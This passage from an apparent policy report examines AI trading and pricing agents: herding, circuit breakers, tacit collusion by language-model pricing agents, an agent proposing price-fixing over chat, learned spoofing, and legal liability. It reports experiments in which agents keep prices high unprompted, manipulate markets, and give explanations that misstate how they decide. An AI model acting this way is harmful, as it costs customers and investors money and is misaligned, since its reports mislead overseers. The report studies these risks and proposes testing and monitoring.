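A simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time. They could give 100 simulated managers the same model and different risk limits, then different models and the same risk limits, and see which group sells together more often. No single firm could make this comparison from its own records. But because Project Logos concerns how managers divide portfolios, its results may have little relevance to agents that trade every few seconds.

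The Bank has run similar exercises with people. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in 2024, about 50 financial firms said how they would act in a market shock, then answered again after learning what the others would do. Some funds had counted on more lending from banks than the banks intended to provide. Breeden said AI makes such exercises more important and should change how the Bank runs them.

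In the same speech, Breeden asked whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She also asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a rule or say what would trigger such a stop.

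Securities regulators have taken a broader approach. On 25 May 2026 their international body, IOSCO, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and non-prescriptive. It has three layers, covers AI systems from development to retirement, and applies to agents as well as older forms of machine learning. The toolkit helps supervisors monitor firms' dependence on AI suppliers and is meant to complement national rules, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

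IOSCO's announcement, *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (Mondo Visione, 2026), lists financial stability among the concerns behind the toolkit. But the toolkit, like the FSB's practices, deals with firms individually. To find agents that would all sell at the same price, a supervisor would have to record each agent's model, data sources and risk limits in the same format and compare them.

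IOSCO is now reviewing how firms handle governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting for AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). This review could help. A standard record of risk limits would be especially useful, because firms already hold this information and supervisors could compare it without access to the models.

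### Whether different models would help

If similar models cause the problem, regulators could require more variety. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the theoretical case for limiting shared dependence on any one model. They show mathematically that a flaw in a shared model remains a common risk however many agents use it, and argue that monitoring and intervening afterwards cannot remove it. Lee also co-wrote the experiment in which models herded less than people. That finding is compatible with this one because it concerns traders copying each other rather than sharing a flaw.

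Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm. Share prices often recover after a sudden fall, so stopping the sales early can still prevent much of the damage, but it doesn't help a fund that has already had to sell at the lowest prices.

Kohli reached a different conclusion by simulating investment agents that traded 20 large US shares, based on returns from 1990 to 2022. Spreading clients across more AI providers had almost no effect on the worst market-wide selling. Varying the agents' risk limits, spreading their sales over time and adding a brake on their combined trading cut that selling by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

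Kohli's model assumes that agents' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, while their risk limits move money out of shares altogether. In the model, differences of opinion therefore do little to prevent a general fall. If an update to a shared AI model made every agent pessimistic about shares in general, dependence on one provider would be more dangerous than it is in the simulation. Even in the simulation, an attack on a single provider would reach about 5.7 times as far as in a diversified market.

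More providers would also make the agents only somewhat more independent. At current chatbot market shares, Kohli's effective number of investors is about 2.0, and perfect diversity among providers would raise it to only 3.5. By the order-flow formula, that increase would reduce the typical size of the agents' combined orders by about a quarter. Ross and colleagues' finding that similarity depends more on capability than on the provider also supports this conclusion.

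Mixing different models can also make markets unstable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that markets with a mix of them could swing widely without any outside shock. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues more generally that the danger depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how their use is distributed, connected and governed.

Regulators who want variety should therefore start with risk limits and the timing of sales. They could publish the distribution of limits without naming firms. A firm could then see, for example, that a third of the market would sell after the same 5% fall, and choose another threshold. Regulators would not need to assign each firm a different limit, which would be arbitrary. They should also check that their own rules do not push firms towards the same limit.

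### Agents that consider the wider market

Breeden's second question is about agents' objectives. Suppose an agent calculates that selling £10 million of shares today rather than over a week would save its customer £40,000. The sudden sale would also lower the price enough to cost other investors £100,000. If the agent's objective counts only its customer's gains and losses, it sells today. If the objective also counted half of other investors' losses, the £50,000 penalty would outweigh the £40,000 saving, and the agent would sell gradually.

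The customer is then £40,000 worse off for the benefit of strangers, which is hard to reconcile with a firm's duty to its customers. The sacrifice may also achieve little if other firms' agents sell anyway. A common rule across firms would spread the cost more fairly, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give other people's losses.

Supervisors would also have to check that agents followed the objective in a crisis. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, instructions changed how models traded, but not reliably. Even after the models were told when herding was the best choice, they took only about 58% of the opportunities to herd in the second version of the experiment. A limit on one agent's share of a day's trading would be cruder than a public policy objective, but much easier to enforce.

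### The case for and against market-wide stops

A market-wide halt could work even if nobody knew why agents were selling. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that a halt gives information time to spread and may prevent panic selling. In the example at the start of this section, a 15-minute halt might give the bank enough time to deny the false report before the agents with risk limits began to sell.

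The main objection to trading halts is that investors may sell faster to get out before one begins. Suppose trading halts after a 7% fall and the market is already down 6%. An agent that must raise £2 million today has a reason to sell immediately, even if it would otherwise have waited for a better price. If thousands of agents do the same, their sales could cause the halt they are trying to avoid. Agents could react faster than people because they can continuously track how close the market is to the threshold.

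China's experience in January 2016 supports the objection. Its new circuit breaker paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two days in its first week. On the second, prices reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the pause, and the authorities then suspended the system.

Circuit breakers worked better in the US. The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The US thresholds are further apart than China's were. After a first halt at 7%, prices must fall another 6 percentage points to trigger the next, compared with 2 points in China, so investors have less reason to rush to sell before it. Other conditions differed too, so the wider spacing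 may not be the reason for the better result.

Halting only AI agents would let other investors keep trading, but exchanges would have to recognise the agents' orders. EU rules already require firms to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, but not to name the underlying language model. After a faulty update to one model, an exchange would therefore have to halt every agent or try to contact the affected firms one by one.

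Adding the model's name to the mark would make it possible to stop only the agents based on that model. But stopping them might not help, because it could remove buyers when they are most needed. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, agents based on the Google model bought some shares as prices fell, although they also sold others.

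## Agents that keep prices high or manipulate markets without being told to

When AI agents set prices for shops, airlines or landlords, customers pay more if the agents never undercut one another. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between them. Some large firms already use AI to set prices. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares (Keppo, Li et al., *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026).

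### Why a price cut may not pay

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures, converted here into pounds, for a market with four sellers whose products each cost £1 to make. If all four charge £2.05, the price a monopoly would choose, each earns about 20p per potential customer. If one seller cuts its price to £1.50, it wins customers from the others and earns 34p, while each rival's profit falls to 8p. If the rivals retaliate and all four end up at the competitive price of £1.33, each earns 8p and none could earn more by changing its own price alone.

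The price cut earns the seller an extra 14p once, then costs it 12p for each period of retaliation. The cut is profitable if retaliation lasts one period, but not if it lasts two.

If retaliation never ends, the decision depends on patience. Let δ be the value today of £1 of profit earned one period later. Keeping the price high is better when

**20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 34 + 8δ / (1 − δ)**

which means δ must be at least 14/26, or about 0.54. A shop that changes its prices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it would easily pass this test. A learning system doesn't need the formula. It can try a few price cuts, find that profits rise and then fall, and stop trying.

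Researchers usually measure the result by how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers obtain:

**(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)**

The measure is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. If sellers would earn 10 under competition and 16 as a monopoly, but actually earn 14, the measure is (14 − 10)/(16 − 10), or about 0.67.

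### From learning programs to language models

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation, updates it from experience and mostly chooses the price with the highest score. On average, profits rose about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

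The programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Many economists therefore doubted that such learning mattered in practice.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own results, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperation, and the agents could not message each other.

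Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets of instructions in the experiment. When the instructions repeated that profit was important, profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the measure was about 0.55. A shopkeeper could easily write either set without thinking about competitors.

The agents' notes suggest that they held back to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's next price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. Average profit was 27.19, compared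 with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the measure was about 0.43.

### Traders that hold back

In a financial market, traders can tacitly collude by trading too little. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £110. Each wants to buy, but buying raises the price and reduces the profit on later purchases. A cartel would buy less than two competitors would.

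*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated two such traders with Q-learning programs, in 1,000 sessions per experiment. In a market with little random trading, the measure was about 0.75. The traders' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel's profits would have been only about 13% above it.

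The programs reacted to unusually large price movements by trading aggressively for a period or two, which reduced everyone's profits. Without access to past prices they could not do this, and the measure fell to zero.

In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs earned extra profits without retaliating against each other. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program stopped trying it. Both programs made this mistake, so both traded too cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and a regulator who looked only for threats and punishments would miss it.

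The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision a second during US trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but the result is better evidence of what such programs can learn than of what they do in today's markets.

### Different models, instructions and numbers of sellers

In tests by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1, told to maximise profit over a long period, kept prices about 22% above the competitive level. The markup was 10% when one agent was impatient, and 7% when one saw less of its competitor's price history. The way impatience is worded also matters, because in one of Fish and colleagues' tests an instruction to prefer earlier profits barely changed prices.

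Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents to 11% with four and 3% with five. But *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that five GPT-4 firms choosing how much to produce still kept prices above the competitive level, so having five sellers does not guarantee competitive prices.

Lee tested the cheapest models from four developers in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. Prices in the table are in the same units as the earlier example, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

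| Models setting the four prices | Profit measure | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT agents' score was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because the agents competed. An authority that checked only profits could therefore mistake such a market for a competitive one, even though it was among the worst for customers.

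Mixing models lowered prices in some markets but not in others. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and markets where they competed with Claude or DeepSeek agents settled at high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Even where retaliation was rare, prices could stay high because the agents had stopped reacting.

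Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how a firm connects the model to its business. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets where customers always buy from the cheapest seller. Agents that set a price every period after seeing competitors' past prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally moved towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. Most of the older learning programs in the study also ended up near that level, so automated pricing does not always lead to tacit collusion.

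### Laboratory markets and real ones

These markets are much simpler than real ones, so the results may not carry over. Each has a few sellers who each sell one product at a constant cost, and no new competitors enter. A real shop may be unable to tell whether its sales fell because a competitor cut its price or because it rained. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complications.

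In tests, prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other. Lee summarises evidence from German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

However, the petrol stations used older software, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using language models for pricing too recently to produce much public data. The experiments are strong evidence that agents can keep prices high without being told to, but weak evidence of how much more customers will pay, particularly since a change of model or wording can move the measure from near 0 to almost 1.

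### Laws that look for an agreement

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the trading programs' behaviour collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers found none. The objection matters in court, although customers lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement but requires some direct or indirect contact between competitors. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Under both laws, a firm may watch its competitors' public prices and respond to them independently, so two agents that reached a high price only by observing each other would probably break neither law.

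Messages between agents would change that. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulation in which agents had an optional chat channel and repeatedly used it to set minimum prices. In one message, an agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round, which would be ordinary price-fixing if one sales manager proposed it to another.

The firms might reply that no employee read the messages. In *Eturas* (2016), a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice said that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it, but that an agency that did know could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself. Courts have not yet settled whether a firm "knows" about a message that only its AI agent has read.

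The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee under the firm's direction, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. US officials take a similar position. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'the model did it' is not compliance". But these statements only establish who is liable for an agreement between competitors, and do not make independent pricing count as an agreement.

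Recent cases and laws have mostly dealt with competitors that share software or data:

- **RealPage.** The US Justice Department accused this supplier of rent-setting software of using landlords' confidential data to help them avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software could no longer use competitors' current private data to set rents, and RealPage could train its models only on such data that was at least a year old.
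- **Las Vegas hotels.** In August 2025 a US appeals court rejected a claim against hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. Buying the same product independently was not enough to restrain trade under the Sherman Act.
- **California.** Since January 2026, state law has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt its prices. It also makes it easier for a lawsuit to survive the first stage.
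- **New York.** A law in force since December 2025 restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords.

Suppose two shops separately ask the same language model to set their prices, and each gives it the other's public prices. California's definition of a shared pricing algorithm might cover the model, but a claimant would still have to show an agreement or pressure. The RealPage restrictions would not help, because the shops share no private data.

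Authorities have other powers, but these are difficult to use. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, though a 1984 appeals court decision required evidence such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason. EU law prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position they hold jointly, but joint dominance is hard to prove.

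### When an agent manipulates a market

An agent can also discover tactics that mislead other traders, such as spoofing. Suppose it must sell 10,000 shares priced at £10. It places orders to buy 200,000 shares just below that price, which other traders take as a sign of strong demand. When the price rises to £10.05, the agent sells its shares for an extra £500 and cancels the buy orders. An agent rewarded for profit could learn this sequence without any instruction to deceive.

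Mizuta (2020) tested a program that searched for profitable strategies in a simulated market. The program discovered market manipulation as a strategy, although its builder had not intended it to.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines market manipulation mainly by its effects. Orders can amount to manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. EU law also requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime when it is intentional.

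US rules depend more on the state of mind of the person responsible. Futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Securities fraud rules require intent or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.

The selling agent would therefore be easier to pursue in the EU. The trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied would probably escape in both places, because they sent no false orders and simply traded less. Other investors would still face less informative prices and find it harder to trade. Trading controls such as kill functions would not help much either, since cautious trading doesn't look like a fault.

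### Whose intent counts

When a person designs a manipulative trading tactic, a court can examine the design. A US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the conviction two years later. His programmer had testified that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". If a learning agent develops such a tactic itself, there may be no similar conversation for a court to examine.

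Firms can remove people even further from the decision. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote pricing agents' instructions to increase profit. The new instructions encouraged small, stable discounts and led to steadier tacit collusion, including in markets the system had not trained on. A firm that read those instructions could still think they described sensible pricing.

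Courts could treat an agent's purpose as the firm's, as they often do with an employee acting for a company, but an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of its purpose. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models' explanations with how the models set prices. The most collusive model's explanations were accurate about its cooperative aims but not about how it reached its decisions. The model whose explanations best matched its decision process still kept prices above the competitive level.

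It is more practical to ask what people at the firm knew and could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm's responsibility for a human agent or a machine normally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. Suppose the selling agent cancels 97% of its large orders and the firm's monitoring team reports this after a week. If managers let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the result or were reckless about it. For orders cancelled before the report, the case would depend on whether the firm should have tested the agent for spoofing.

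Foreseeability also changes over time. A shop that used a pricing agent in 2022 could reasonably say that nobody had warned it about tacit collusion by language models. Several years of published experiments have made that defence much weaker, but in the US and EU a high price still does not count as an agreement just because it was foreseeable.

Penalising only the firm that leads prices upwards, or only the firm that gains most, would often miss part of the problem. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market in Lee's experiment, the Gemini agents helped to keep prices high, but the DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more, with a profit measure of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for Gemini.

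### What a deployer could be asked to do

Before launch, a firm could test its agent against copies of itself, agents built on other models and a simple program that always undercuts its rivals. The test should use the same instructions, data and update schedule as the live product, because Bichler and colleagues found that these can determine the result.

Testers need more than one run to detect this problem reliably, because it may appear in only some runs. In 4 of Lee's 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stuck at 3.00, far above the monopoly level. If a fifth of markets end that way, five test runs would miss the problem about 33% of the time, and 20 runs would miss it about 1% of the time. Testers can also force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others retaliate, but a lack of retaliation doesn't prove that the agents are competing.

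Testing against competitors' actual agents is harder, because two firms that exchanged pricing agents would reveal the kind of plans they are expected to keep private under competition law. A competition authority or an independent laboratory could run the test instead and tell each firm only about its own agent.

A pricing agent's decision log should include each price it set, the competitors' prices it received and its instructions at the time. The agent's written reasoning can help show when it began to avoid price cuts, but the absence of any sign of wrongdoing in that reasoning should not be enough to clear the firm. A trading agent's log should also include cancelled orders, since spoofing may not be visible in completed trades.

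After launch, the firm could monitor prices, costs and sales together. If wholesale costs fall by 10% and the agent's prices stay the same for months, someone should find out why. There may be an innocent reason, such as a better product or a shortage elsewhere. An authority would be better placed to tell whether the reason is innocent or the agent is keeping prices high, because it could compare several sellers.

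If the agent does keep prices high, the firm could limit the price data it receives. Removing past prices ended the retaliation in the trading simulation, and unequal access to price data weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. But an agent without access to competitors' prices may also fail to match their discounts. Supporters of pricing software similarly argue that landlords who respond faster to market conditions may lower rents sooner in a downturn (Fisher, 2025). A ban on using competitors' public prices could therefore leave some customers paying more.

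An instruction not to collude is easy to add, but firms should not rely on it. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to such an instruction. According to Lee's summary of *Institutional AI* (2026), a similar ban had no such effect, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. A firm that adds the instruction should therefore repeat its tests, and a regulator should ask for the test results as well as the wording of the instruction.
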